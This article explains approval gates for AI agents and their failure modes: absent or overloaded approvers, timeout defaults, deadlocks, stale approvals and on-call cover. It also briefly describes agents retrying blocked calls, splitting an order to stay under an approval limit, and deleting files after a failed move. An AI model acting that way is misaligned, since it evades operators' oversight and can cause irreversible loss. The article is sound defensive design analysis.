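# Failures of human approval in AI systems: absent approvers, review backlogs and drifting agent confidence

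## What an approval gate is and what it assumes

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to work through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads what has happened so far and picks an action, such as searching a database, editing a file, sending an email or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries it out. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines an agent as a component built on a language model that can reason autonomously and call tools, which are functions that other software makes available to it. Because an agent can act through tools, its mistakes can go beyond a chatbot's wrong answers to deleting the wrong file or paying the wrong company.

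For this reason, developers often make some actions wait for a person. An approval gate is a point where software holds an agent's action until a person, called the approver, allows or refuses it. Escalation is when the agent hands that decision to the approver. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes approval gates as the de facto safety response across the frameworks developers use to build agents.

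A gate can fail without anyone trying to get past it. The approver may be at lunch, or requests may arrive faster than people can read them. The agent may also be most confident in the cases where it is wrong, so those cases never reach a person.

### One order, step by step

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for building rules into the software around an agent. Its example is an agent that places a company's orders with suppliers and must ask for approval before placing any order of €50,000 or more. Two procurement managers share the job of answering, and they have 600 seconds to do so. No company runs this agent, but the paper specifies it in full, including the managers' office hours.

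Suppose the agent's model proposes an order for €62,000 worth of pumps. It produces a structured request that names the purchasing tool, the amount and the supplier. Before anything is bought, software outside the model checks the request against a list of rules. The relevant rule here simply compares the amount with €50,000, which takes a few milliseconds and doesn't depend on the model's own assessment of the order. Besanson keeps the check this simple because consulting another language model would bring back the unpredictability that the check is meant to limit.

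Other gates apply a broader test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this one:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

The agent must ask for approval if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the action costs more than the agent may spend alone. Besanson's rule is roughly the last condition. The confidence condition is harder to get right because someone or something has to produce the estimate.

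The pumps exceed the limit, so the software holds the order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) specifies that, during a hold, the system registers the pending action, suspends the agent, notifies the approver, and resumes only when an answer comes back. In the purchasing example, the notice goes to the managers, and whoever takes it can approve, refuse or change the order. The software checks a changed order again, since the new version might break a different rule. If the order is refused, the agent goes back to planning. A system's timeout default is what it does with a request when nobody answers in time. Here, the software denies the order after 600 seconds without an answer.

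Besanson calls the 600 seconds a "reversibility window", the time in which an action can still be undone. The name is odd because a held order leaves nothing to undo. "Decision window", the time in which an answer is still useful, fits better. Ten minutes also seems short for a purchase of pumps, and the same specification gives the person who vets new suppliers four hours.

If a manager approves, the software places the order and records whom the agent acted for, which agent planned the order and which one executed it, the tool, the authority behind the action, the rule that applied, and the manager's decision.

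### Before, during and after

"Human in the loop" can mean a person who approves an order before it goes out, one who watches orders going out and can stop them, or one who reads through last month's orders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes these as approval checkpoints, on-the-loop monitoring and batch review, or more plainly, approval, supervision and audit.

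Approvers, supervisors and auditors differ in what they can still do. An approver who refuses the pump order delays the company somewhat. A supervisor can interrupt an action only while it is running, which helps with a job that takes hours but hardly at all with an order that a computer places in a second. An auditor can cancel the order if the supplier agrees, and can tighten the rules for next time. Some systems ask for approval after the agent has already done something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes that as notification, not control, which seems right.

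Supervision, auditing and approval also differ in what happens when the person is missing. If a supervisor leaves, the agent carries on unwatched, and if an auditor never opens the file, nobody learns what it contains. Only approval makes the work wait for an answer, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens to a held action if the approver is absent.

Besanson compared approval with audit in a simulation, using batches of 1,000 orders and an agent rewarded only for spending as much as possible. With audit alone, about 27 orders per batch went out above the limit without approval. With the gate, none did, because the simulated check never made a mistake. When Besanson let the check miss 10% of violations and enforcement fail 5% of the time, between three and four such orders per batch got through. The gate produced about 160 approval requests per batch, most of them because of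 a separate rule on first-time suppliers. The simulation measured whether orders went to review, not whether a reviewer would have spotted a bad one.

The Singapore document treats sending every action to a person for approval as already impossible for agents that carry out long chains of actions. It recommends requiring human decisions at chosen points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Somebody has to choose those points, and they may choose the wrong ones.

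### Three assumptions

A gate like the one in the purchasing example protects the company only if three things hold:

- Someone is there to answer.
- That person can judge the request properly within the decision window.
- The agent escalates the right cases.

Each can fail while the other two hold.

An approval gate assumes that someone is available to answer. The two managers work from 9:00 to 18:00, Monday to Friday, which is 45 of the week's 168 hours. An on-call contact covers the remaining hours, and if nobody is available the software denies the order. If the agent requests approval for the pumps at 18:20 on a Friday and the on-call contact misses the request, the plant goes through the weekend without them, even though the agent was right to ask and either manager would have approved the order after a proper look. In Besanson's pseudocode, a timeout does more damage than a refusal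 would, because it ends the agent's whole run, whereas a refusal only sends the agent back to plan again.

Next, suppose a manager is at her desk but doesn't have enough time to review every request properly. Besanson assumes that she has ten minutes for each review and needs six on average, with review times following an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are very long. About 19% of reviews ($e^{-600/360}$) would then need more than ten minutes, even when no other request is waiting. The manager can let those requests lapse or hurry. Say the agent has added a zero to the price of the pumps, which should have cost €6,200. With two more requests on her screen, she spends forty seconds on this one, recognises the supplier's name and approves it.

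Six minutes may be optimistic. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what a competent approver has to do at each decision: assess it as an expert in the task, anticipate side effects, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done. They conclude that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable. Careful reviewers also disagree, so an approver's judgement cannot always be checked against one right answer. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by hand for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement on which ones were risky was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

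Finally, suppose it is a quiet Tuesday and both managers are free. The agent misreads a stock list and orders €48,000 of seals that the warehouse already holds. No one receives an approval request. The rule worked as written, but it was based on price, and the error was unrelated to price. A confidence threshold would have caught the order only if the agent's confidence had dropped, which depends on calibration, the match between how sure an agent is and how often it is right.

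These failures are hard to notice because all three can leave a clean record. Besanson built a checker that reads an agent's record and tests, for each action, whether the software evaluated every rule that applied, whether it did so at a permitted point, whether the response matched the one in the specification, and whether the chain of authority was complete. The Friday denial should pass, because denial is the specified response to silence. The forty-second approval should pass too. The record holds the manager's decision, but the fields that Besanson lists do not include how long she looked or what she opened. The seals pass because the approval rule never applied to them. Besanson acknowledges that a clean record shows that the system followed its specification, and that the specification may be wrong.

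*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what oversight achieves (what people detect, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much they have to keep in mind, and how well things recover), not just whether an approval button exists. For the purchasing agent, a modest version would log when each notice arrived and when someone opened it. It would also have a person read a random sample of the orders that never triggered the gate, because the company otherwise has no routine way to find the seals.

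### What EU law requires, and from when

Besanson names Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as the source of the €50,000 rule. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is much more general. It applies only to systems classed as high-risk under the Act. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it isn't working properly, and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to interpret its output, override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it safely.

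None of this requires an approval gate, and a well-placed supervisor with a stop button could meet much of it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, adds that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. Article 14 requires human confirmation before action in only one case, remote biometric identification, which is the first entry in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, the Act's list of high-risk uses. At least two competent people must separately verify a match, with an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Article 14 sets no response time or staffing level, and it has no rule for what happens when nobody answers. The 600 seconds and the €50,000 are the company's own choices, as Besanson acknowledges.

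According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart that identifies the procurement managers doesn't show whether one of them will be available at 18:20 on a Friday.

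Probably none of this would bind the purchasing agent, because company purchasing is not among the Annex III areas in Besanson's table. The table lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, the courts and elections. An agent that ranks job applicants would be different, because employment is on the list.

Article 14 does not apply to anyone yet. Under the original timetable, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, it would have applied to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law a year later. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), proposed in 2025 and made law in July 2026, postponed both dates because, according to its preamble, technical standards arrived late and national authorities were slow to set up. The new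 dates in the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives the 2028 date. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. Under the amendment, a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

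## What should happen when no one answers an approval request

EU law has no rule for an approver's silence, so whoever builds an approval gate has to write one. Most published advice is to refuse the action. Refusing is usually right for a purchase order but can be badly wrong for a car stopped in the middle of a junction.

### Absence, backlog and refusal

Approver unavailability means nobody entitled to answer a request will look at it within its decision window. In a backlog, an approver is at work but has other requests to answer first. A refusal is an answer because a person looked at the action and said no.

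Temporal makes software for running long processes, and its *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* lists several ways requests miss their approvers. Requests get buried in an inbox, approvers are out, restarts wipe the record of a request, and deadlines pass unnoticed. Sometimes a request goes to a channel that nobody in particular has to watch. *The Approval Queue Nobody Drains*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, argues that a queue assigned to five people effectively has no owner.

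An agent may also need approval when nobody is expected to be there, such as during a job scheduled for 3 a.m. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around an agent, recommends deciding separately for each piece of work whether a person is present, and counting someone as present only if their own message started that work. Otherwise, one message in the afternoon can mark a whole conversation as attended, and that night's scheduled jobs will wait for someone who went home hours ago. If nobody is marked as present, the software should refuse the request immediately and give the reason.

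An absent approver and a busy one look the same to the waiting agent. Operators can tell them apart by tracking the number of pending requests and the age of the oldest, as tianpan.co suggests. If two requests have each waited eight hours, the approver is probably on holiday. If forty requests are pending and none is older than ten minutes, a batch has probably just arrived. Asking for approval less often would help when the approver is busy, but not when the approver is absent.

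### Pending, approved, refused, expired

An approval request starts as pending and ends as approved, refused or expired. It expires when the decision window closes without an answer. Some systems report an expired request as refused. Microsoft's *Chapter 5*, a tutorial on writing rules for agents, has a separate status for timeouts, but its worked example still gives "deny" as the final decision on a request that nobody read.

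A refusal and an expired request both stop the action, but they mean different things. If a manager refuses the pump order, the agent learns that something is wrong with it and should plan a different one. An expired request gives the agent no information about the order, which may still be fine on Monday. A company that studies its refusals to find out what the agent gets wrong would also be misled if half of them were requests that expired while the manager was at lunch. Joshi describes a program that answers "cancel" to an open request when it shuts down, which then counts as a refusal. Joshi's design marks such a request as expired and tells the model that nobody refused it.

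If a request expires after ten minutes, a manager who clicks "approve" in the eleventh shouldn't trigger the order. The sample agent in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* gives each request its own identifier and ignores any answer whose identifier doesn't match the pending request's. This also stops a click meant for one order from approving another.

### The possible timeout defaults

When the decision window closes, a system can do one of four things:

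- **Refuse:** the action does not happen.
- **Allow:** the action goes ahead as if someone had approved it.
- **Keep waiting:** the request stays open, so the window never really closes.
- **Move to a prepared safe state:** the system does something else that its designers chose in advance, such as parking the car or undoing a half-made change.

Published guidance mostly favours refusing the action. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists approval without a timeout policy or escalation path as a common mistake, because agents then stall indefinitely. It describes the safe fallback as typically blocking the operation. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls agents' actions, recommends refusal when an approval times out. For actions that the software has paused to gather more context, it requires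 refusal by default and forbids letting them through.

Agno's *Timeout*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building agents, is an exception. When no one answers, a developer can have the system approve the step, skip it or cancel the whole job. Agno suggests approving when the output is low-risk and delay is costly. Its example is an email about a team lunch, which a reviewer has five minutes to check. Approving the email by default seems harmless, but it makes the review closer to a chance to object than a requirement for approval.

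### The case for refusing

Besanson requires the gate to refuse any request that no approver can deal with in time. Allowing the action instead would make the gate a "no-op under load", a step that does nothing when there is a lot to check. Suppose the purchasing agent normally produces ten large orders a day and the managers read them all. One day it produces sixty, the managers read fifteen, and the other forty-five go out unread. Even if the managers catch every bad order they read, the gate stops only about a quarter of the bad orders that day.

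Refusing by default has a matching problem, though. On the same day it would block forty-five orders, most of them probably good. Load makes both defaults worse, so load alone can't settle which is better. That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $b$ be the share of unanswered requests that a careful approver would have refused, $H$ the average harm when one of those goes ahead, and $D$ the average cost of blocking a good one. Refusing is the cheaper default when

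$$bH > (1-b)D$$

The number of unanswered requests multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. If one order in fifty is bad, refusing is cheaper as long as a bad order does more than 49 times as much damage as a delayed good one. For a mistaken €62,000 order that the supplier won't take back, refusing is cheaper if the average delay costs less than about €1,265. A weekend without spare pumps may well cost less than that, but a weekend with the plant standing still would cost far more.

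Microsoft argues that allowing by default should be rare because an unimportant action would not have needed approval. This is a good reason to think that $H$ is large, but it doesn't show whether $D$ is large or small. The usual case for refusing depends on $D$ being small. It is based on the assumptions that doing nothing is safe, that someone can still approve the action later, and that the agent will accept the refusal.

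### When doing nothing is dangerous

A driverless car that can't interpret a junction might ask a remote worker whether to proceed. If nobody answers and the software refuses by default, the car stays where it is with traffic on every side, as robotaxis did in San Francisco's 2025 blackout. Letting it drive on unsupervised could be worse. The car needs a prepared safe state, such as a stop at the kerb, and permission to go there without asking anyone.

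Control engineers have long worked this way. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) cites Simplex, a design that switches to a backup when the main controller's action may be unsafe. But this only works if a backup is available. A car already in a junction may have no clear kerb to pull over to, so it is better to request approval before the car enters.

The same is true of a half-finished database change. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old table to a new one. It copies them, points half of the company's programs at the new table, and then asks permission to switch the rest. If the request expires and the software refuses it, some programs will write to one table and some to the other, and the tables will differ more every hour. The original state is the safe one, so the software should undo the steps already taken when the request times out. Better still,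 the agent could request approval for the whole change before it writes anything, so that a refusal leaves everything as it was.

### Refusals that nobody can put right later

The late purchase order is the easy case because a manager can approve a fresh request on Monday, and the order is delayed only by a weekend. Even then, someone has to find out on Monday that the original order didn't go through.

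An urgent repair at night is harder. The compressor in a food company's cold store fails at two in the morning, and an agent asks to call out an engineer for €3,000. The on-call contact sleeps through the notice, so the request is refused by default. By nine the food has spoiled because a sound request was refused, and approving the repair then won't save it.

A person can prepare for this by giving a standing permission, for example to call an engineer from an agreed list for up to €4,000 if the store warms past a set temperature. This differs from allowing by default because somebody has considered the action beforehand. AWS advises limiting such permissions to a specific command, resource or set of parameters and making them easy to withdraw. For riskier operations, it advises either ruling them out or reconfirming them regularly. Joshi also accepts that people will have to redesign unattended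 jobs so that the agent can decide without asking.

The cold store also shows the problem with Besanson's "reversibility window", which uses one number for both the time available to undo an action and the time available to wait for an answer. The first starts when the action happens and the second when the agent asks, and neither can be worked out from the other. Nobody can recall a newsletter emailed to 10,000 customers, so the time for undoing it is zero, but its approval can easily wait until tomorrow. A single number would force the software to refuse the newsletter at once. By contrast, the company can cancel the engineer's visit cheaply until the van sets off, but an answer is useful only while the food is still cold.

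Scoring urgency and reversibility separately gives the designer better options. If an action is urgent and easy to undo, it may make sense for the software to go ahead and for a person to check soon afterwards. If an action is not urgent and impossible to undo, the software can hold it for a long time and then refuse it. Actions that are both urgent and impossible to undo are hard to handle, and the designer needs either a prepared safe state or a person who is certain to answer.

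### What a refused agent does next

A refusal limits a risk only if the agent gives up on the action, and agents often try again. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested software that blocks tool calls that break a rule. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, almost two per action. When the software reported which requirement was missing, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents corrected and completed rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

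Repeating a blocked call does no direct harm if the gate holds, although each attempt may send the approver another notice. Trying a different route to the same end is more worrying. The €50,000 rule applies to each order separately, so an agent whose €62,000 order has expired could place two orders for €31,000, and neither would trigger an approval request. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) includes a public incident in which a command to move some files failed and the coding agent then deleted the originals, losing five project directories that had no backup. That agent was blocked by an error rather than a refusal, but a refusal could plausibly have the same effect.

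Joshi recommends that a refusal name its source (a person, a rule, or the absence of anyone to answer) and state that the action did not happen. For firm prohibitions, it should also forbid workarounds. Joshi leaves open whether models obey, and judging by the *LEANGUARD* figures, an explanation seems to help but not to solve the problem. Besanson's design avoids workarounds by ending the agent's run at a timeout, but this loses all the other work the agent had in progress. A narrower fix would be to block the obvious workarounds, for instance by adding up orders to the same supplier over a week.

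Refusing by default can also stop work that a person has already authorised. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* found three such episodes. In one, a user had turned off approval requests and authorised the deletion of specific files and cache folders. The software still rejected the deletions, and its only explanation was "blocked by policy".

### What waiting costs

Since refusing is so awkward, the system could wait instead. Waiting needn't use much computing power. Temporal's software, for example, saves the agent's state and uses no computing resources until an answer arrives. The problem is that the agent may hold something other programs need while it waits. If the database change has locked the customer table against other changes, every other program that needs to write to that table must wait for the approver too.

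*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that stores the action awaiting approval and lets the agent work on other tasks until the answer comes. This works only for tasks that don't depend on the answer. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* therefore requires the software to hold any action that needs the output of a held one, and to start refusing actions once the number of held actions passes a limit.

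Two waiting agents can also block each other permanently. Suppose the purchasing agent has locked the department's budget while it waits for a procurement manager to approve the pumps. The manager won't approve them until the supplier's file shows a completed background check. A second agent has locked that file while it waits for a compliance officer, who won't sign off until the fee for the check is booked against the locked budget. Neither request will ever be approved, even though both approvers are available and their conditions are reasonable.

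Computer scientists call this a deadlock. tianpan.co's *The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars* applies to approvals the four Coffman conditions, named in 1971, which all have to hold for a deadlock to occur:

- **Mutual exclusion:** only one agent at a time can use the budget or the file.
- **Hold and wait:** each agent keeps what it has locked while it waits for more.
- **No preemption:** nothing can take a lock away from an agent.
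- **Circular wait:** each agent needs something that the other one holds.

Two agents that never need each other's records can't form a circle, so the post's claim that systems of several agents with human approval meet all four conditions by default is too strong. The conditions are still useful because breaking any one of them prevents a deadlock. A timeout breaks the third if the software releases the agent's locks when the request expires. If it only marks the request as expired, the deadlock remains. Even when the locks are released, both agents may start again at the same moment and form the same circle, so it is safer to make every agent lock the budget before the supplier's file, or lock nothing until the request is approved.

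A circular dependency can form with only one agent. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into automatic gates, and one of its draft rules for a shop would have blocked every action until the agent had verified the customer's identity. Verification required looking up the customer, which was itself an action, so the agent could never have done anything. A check on the draft rules caught the mistake before the gate went live.

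### Approvals that arrive after the facts have changed

A long wait also means that an approval may rest on outdated information. A manager who approves the pumps on Monday is relying on the price, stock level and budget from Friday, when the request was made. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

Shraga and colleagues measured how approvals age in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as they run, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the actions that were acceptable when proposed were no longer acceptable eight simulator steps later. An automatic checker approved the actions, and simulator steps aren't comparable to hours in an office, so these percentages are weak evidence about human approvers. The rate of change also varied by system. In the marketplace, the share of proposed actions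 whose verdict had changed in either direction rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, it was already near 48% after one step and barely changed after that.

Their remedy is to give each approval a lifetime, which is roughly

$$\text{lifetime} = \frac{\text{distance from the limit}}{\text{recent change per step}}$$

The sensor network may lose at most 10% of its data packets. If it is losing 6% and that rate has recently changed by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. With this rule, between 0 and 1.8% of the approvals went stale. The rule relies on recent change, so a sudden jump can still make an approval stale before it expires.

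A purchasing agent has no such smooth quantity to follow, and for most agents the simpler remedy is to check the action again just before carrying it out. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, the software treats a person's approval as one more fact and evaluates the action again, rather than starting it immediately. Besanson's procedure repeats the gate's checks only if the manager changed the order. Skipping them hardly matters after ten minutes, but it could after the four hours allowed for vetting a supplier. According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), neither LangChain's approval component nor OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, rechecks the approval policy or the outside world when an approved tool runs.

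The second check should test the facts the approval was based on. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, use the example of a data snapshot that an agent wants to put into service. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's record, but only the failed validation makes the action unsafe. Software that stops whenever the record has changed would block the action in both cases, while software that checks whether the snapshot is still valid at the moment of the write would block it only after the failed validation. For the pumps, that means checking the price, the budget and whether the plant still needs them.

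If the second check fails, someone has to approve again, which can be irritating. In an airline test in *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the agent's second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent then passed the customer to a human, though it could have asked the customer to confirm again. *NOMOS* defends the block because a silent retry can differ from what the customer agreed to.

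### What current tools do when nobody is there

Documentation for widely used tools shows less agreement than the guidance does, and waiting is common.

| Tool | What it does without an answer | What happens to the rest of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with prompts turned off | Refuses at once | The run continues, and the final result lists the refusals |
| Claude Agent SDK | Waits without limit | Pauses; the developer can save the session and resume later |
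| LangGraph | Waits without limit | Pauses; the interrupted step later restarts from its beginning |
| Temporal's sample agent | Cancels after five minutes | The run ends with a timeout result |
| AWS Step Functions | Waits up to a year, unless the developer sets a shorter limit | Pauses, then fails with a timeout error if a shorter limit runs out |
| Agno | Waits without limit, unless the developer sets a deadline | Pauses; after a deadline, the step or job follows the developer's choice |

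Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, comes closest to Joshi's advice. A developer who starts an unattended run can declare that nobody will answer. The software then refuses any action that would have needed a person's approval, sends the model a message that nobody can approve the action and that it should not retry, and removes the tool for asking the user questions. The run ends with a list of refusals, which someone can put right in the morning. Without that setting, a run connected to a program that handles approvals waits for its response. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a similar mode for locked-down scripts, which refuses nearly everything the developer hasn't approved beforehand. Developers who build their own agents with the company's toolkit get the opposite default, an approval step that can stay open indefinitely.

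LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, saves the agent's progress and waits for an answer. When the answer comes, it runs the interrupted step again from the start, including any code before the pause. An agent that creates a database record and then asks for approval can therefore create the record twice. LangChain warns developers about this and advises them to recheck prices, stock and policy after a long pause.

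Agno lets developers set a deadline but checks it only when something resumes the job, so a five-minute limit that passes on Friday evening may not take effect until Monday. Joshi noted how five other agent programs handle unanswered requests, and four waited without a limit, although Joshi did not record their versions. AWS warns against approvals without a timeout policy, but its *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* gives the one-year limit as the default.

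## Arranging cover for an absent approver

A timeout default determines what happens to a request that nobody answers, but it is usually better for somebody else to answer it. When the pump order arrives at 18:20 on a Friday, a colleague on call, a deputy or a duty manager could respond. The managers could also have settled the matter before they went home.

tianpan.co's *When No One Answers the Escalation* treats this as a staffing problem. A developer can write the code that asks for approval in an afternoon, but the company then has to pay people to answer for as long as the agent runs. AWS's guidance for agent systems therefore begins by cutting the number of requests that need anyone. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, lets medium-risk ones go ahead while an operator gets a notice, and holds only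 high-risk or irreversible ones for approval. If the first reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request should pass to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. AWS also advises watching the number of waiting requests.

AWS's advice isn't entirely consistent. Its page on critical decisions suggests one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes to data, which the three-tier scheme would let through if they were reversible. A company that follows the stricter page will need far more cover. AWS doesn't specify how long each reviewer should have, and with some of its services the developer has to build the hand-over from one reviewer to the next.

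### What a rota costs

An on-call rota names the person who must answer at each hour, including nights and weekends. Google's *Being On-Call* describes the rotas for the engineers who keep the company's services running. Two engineers, a primary and a secondary, are on call at any moment, and nobody should spend more than 25% of their time on call. This requires at least eight engineers, but the purchasing company has only two managers.

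On-call cover costs more when approvers must respond faster. According to Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018), Google paid engineers 33% of their normal rate for on-call hours outside the working day if they had to respond within 30 minutes, and 66% if they had to respond within five. The purchasing managers' office hours leave 123 hours a week uncovered. At Google's rates, keeping one person on five-minute call for those hours would cost about 81 hours' pay a week, or two full-time salaries, and a backup would double that. If the decision window were an hour instead of ten minutes, the company could pay the 33% rate and halve the cost.

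When people swap shifts without updating the rota, alerts go to someone who believes they are off duty. *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation*, an engineer's personal post, makes the primary on-call person responsible for arranging planned absences with the secondary in advance.

### Two approvers and the 1% gap

Suppose two approvers are each reachable 90% of the time and their absences are independent. Both are then absent 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Besanson's simulated agent made about 160 approval requests per 1,000 orders, so about 16 of them would go unanswered with a single approver, and one or two would if a second approver provided cover.

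Independence is a lot to ask of two people in the same department. They take the same public holidays, and their alerts may go through the same chat channel. Let $c$ be the share of time in which some shared cause removes both, and let $q$ be each person's chance of being away the rest of the time. If each is still absent 10% of the time overall, then

$$\text{gap} = c + (1-c)q^2, \qquad q = \frac{0.1-c}{1-c}$$

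With $c$ at 5%, the gap is 5.3%, more than five times the independent figure. Five percent of a working year is about twelve days, and public holidays and a Christmas shutdown could easily add up to that. A third approver who shares the same holidays would reduce the gap only to 5.0%, because it can't fall below $c$ however many colleagues are added.

Office hours are also a shared cause of absence. If the agent runs all week, each of the two managers is away for 73% of it. If their absences were independent, both would be away 54% of the time, but they keep the same hours, so the real figure is 73%. A backup in another time zone would therefore help more than a third manager with the same hours. Sending the backup's alert by telephone instead of chat would remove another shared cause of failure at little cost.

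### Splitting 600 seconds between three people

Besanson gives the procurement managers 600 seconds as a group. A hand-over chain would divide that time between a first approver, a backup and a duty manager. Giving each of them 200 seconds works badly because, with Besanson's average review time of six minutes, even someone who starts at once has only a 43% chance of finishing, and the next person then has to start the review again.

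It is better to limit how long each person has to accept a request, and to let whoever accepts it use the remaining time for the review. In the table, each person has 90 seconds to accept and is assumed to use all of it. Review times follow the same exponential distribution as before.

| Person | Alert goes out at | Must accept by | Time left to review | Reviews finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
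| First approver | 0 s | 90 s | 510 s | 76% |
| Backup | 90 s | 180 s | 420 s | 69% |
| Duty manager | 180 s | 270 s | 330 s | 60% |

If each of the three approvers is independently reachable 90% of the time, someone in this chain answers about 75% of requests before the window closes, compared with 68% for the first approver alone. All three are unreachable for only one request in a thousand. Nearly all the other failures happen because the reviewer doesn't finish in time, so adding a fourth person would barely help. Extending the window to half an hour would raise the share answered to 99%.

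Ninety seconds is also too short for someone at home. Two people held to Google's five-minute response standard, alerted one after the other, could use all 600 seconds before either opened the order. Outside office hours, the company would have to alert both at once or allow more time.

People can break the escalation chain without meaning to. An approver may tap "accept" to silence the phone and then forget the request, so it never reaches anyone else. The software can guard against this by passing the request on if the person who accepted it hasn't opened it within a minute. A first approver may also learn to ignore alerts because the backup always deals with them. If the first approver is supposed to be reachable 90% of the time but the backup handles 40% of the requests, the company isn't following its written rota.

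### What the backup doesn't know

Suppose the first manager heard last week that the pump supplier is close to bankruptcy. The backup doesn't know this, sees a sensible order from a familiar company, and approves it on time.

AWS recommends giving reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions. This would help the backup notice an extra zero in the price, but it wouldn't help with the supplier, because the agent can't pass on what only the manager knows. In the on-call post, the secondary goes through recent issues with the primary once or twice a day, which takes only a few minutes and probably passes on some of this knowledge. Writing such facts into the supplier's file would be more reliable, since the duty manager could read them too.

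A backup who lacks the background can still provide some cover. The company could let that person refuse any order, approve routine orders from established suppliers, and hold the rest for longer where delay would do little harm. It could also ask the backup to decide a sample of old orders from the same information, then compare the answers with the first approver's to see how much the backup misses. Some disagreement is normal even between careful reviewers, so the comparison is mainly useful for finding out which facts the backup didn't have.

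### Deputies and permissions arranged in advance

A manager going on holiday can give a deputy the authority to approve orders for a fortnight. This requires little beyond the deputy's time, and a person still looks at every order. But under Besanson's rule for chains of agents, an action may use only the authority that every agent in the chain holds, so that handing work along never increases anyone's power. Applied to people, the rule would prevent a deputy with a €20,000 limit from approving €62,000 of pumps on the manager's behalf. The company therefore has to raise the deputy's own limit openly and give the increase an end date, or the deputy may still have the higher limit a year later. The manager also shouldn't choose the person who requests the purchases, because that person would then be approving their own requests.

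Advance permission, such as the €4,000 allowance for calling an engineer when the cold store warms, removes the need for even a deputy. AWS points out that this moves human judgement from the moment of the action to the moment of the grant. Even a narrow grant can go wrong if it is used repeatedly. If the thermometer breaks and reads high every night, thirty permitted call-outs could cost €120,000. A limit on total spending, or on the number of uses before someone must look again, would cap the loss. The grant also needs an expiry date, because the person who set the temperature and the price can't be relied on to revisit them when the equipment changes.

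### Emergency access

Hospitals use "break-glass" access for cases that nobody foresaw. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it, a clinician can override the normal controls on a patient's record in an emergency but must give a reason. The software logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards. At the cold store, a night supervisor could use the same arrangement to call the engineer and explain the decision in the morning. Only a person should have this power, because an agent that could use it alone would be allowing its own actions by default.

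The main danger is that people will use the emergency route for ordinary work. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined one hospital's access logs and found emergency-style access too frequent and widespread to count as an exception. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian figures showing that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way, and that about 45% of users had done so. Reviewing 50,000 records at two minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. No hospital is likely to do that properly, and unreviewed emergency access works the same way as ordinary access.

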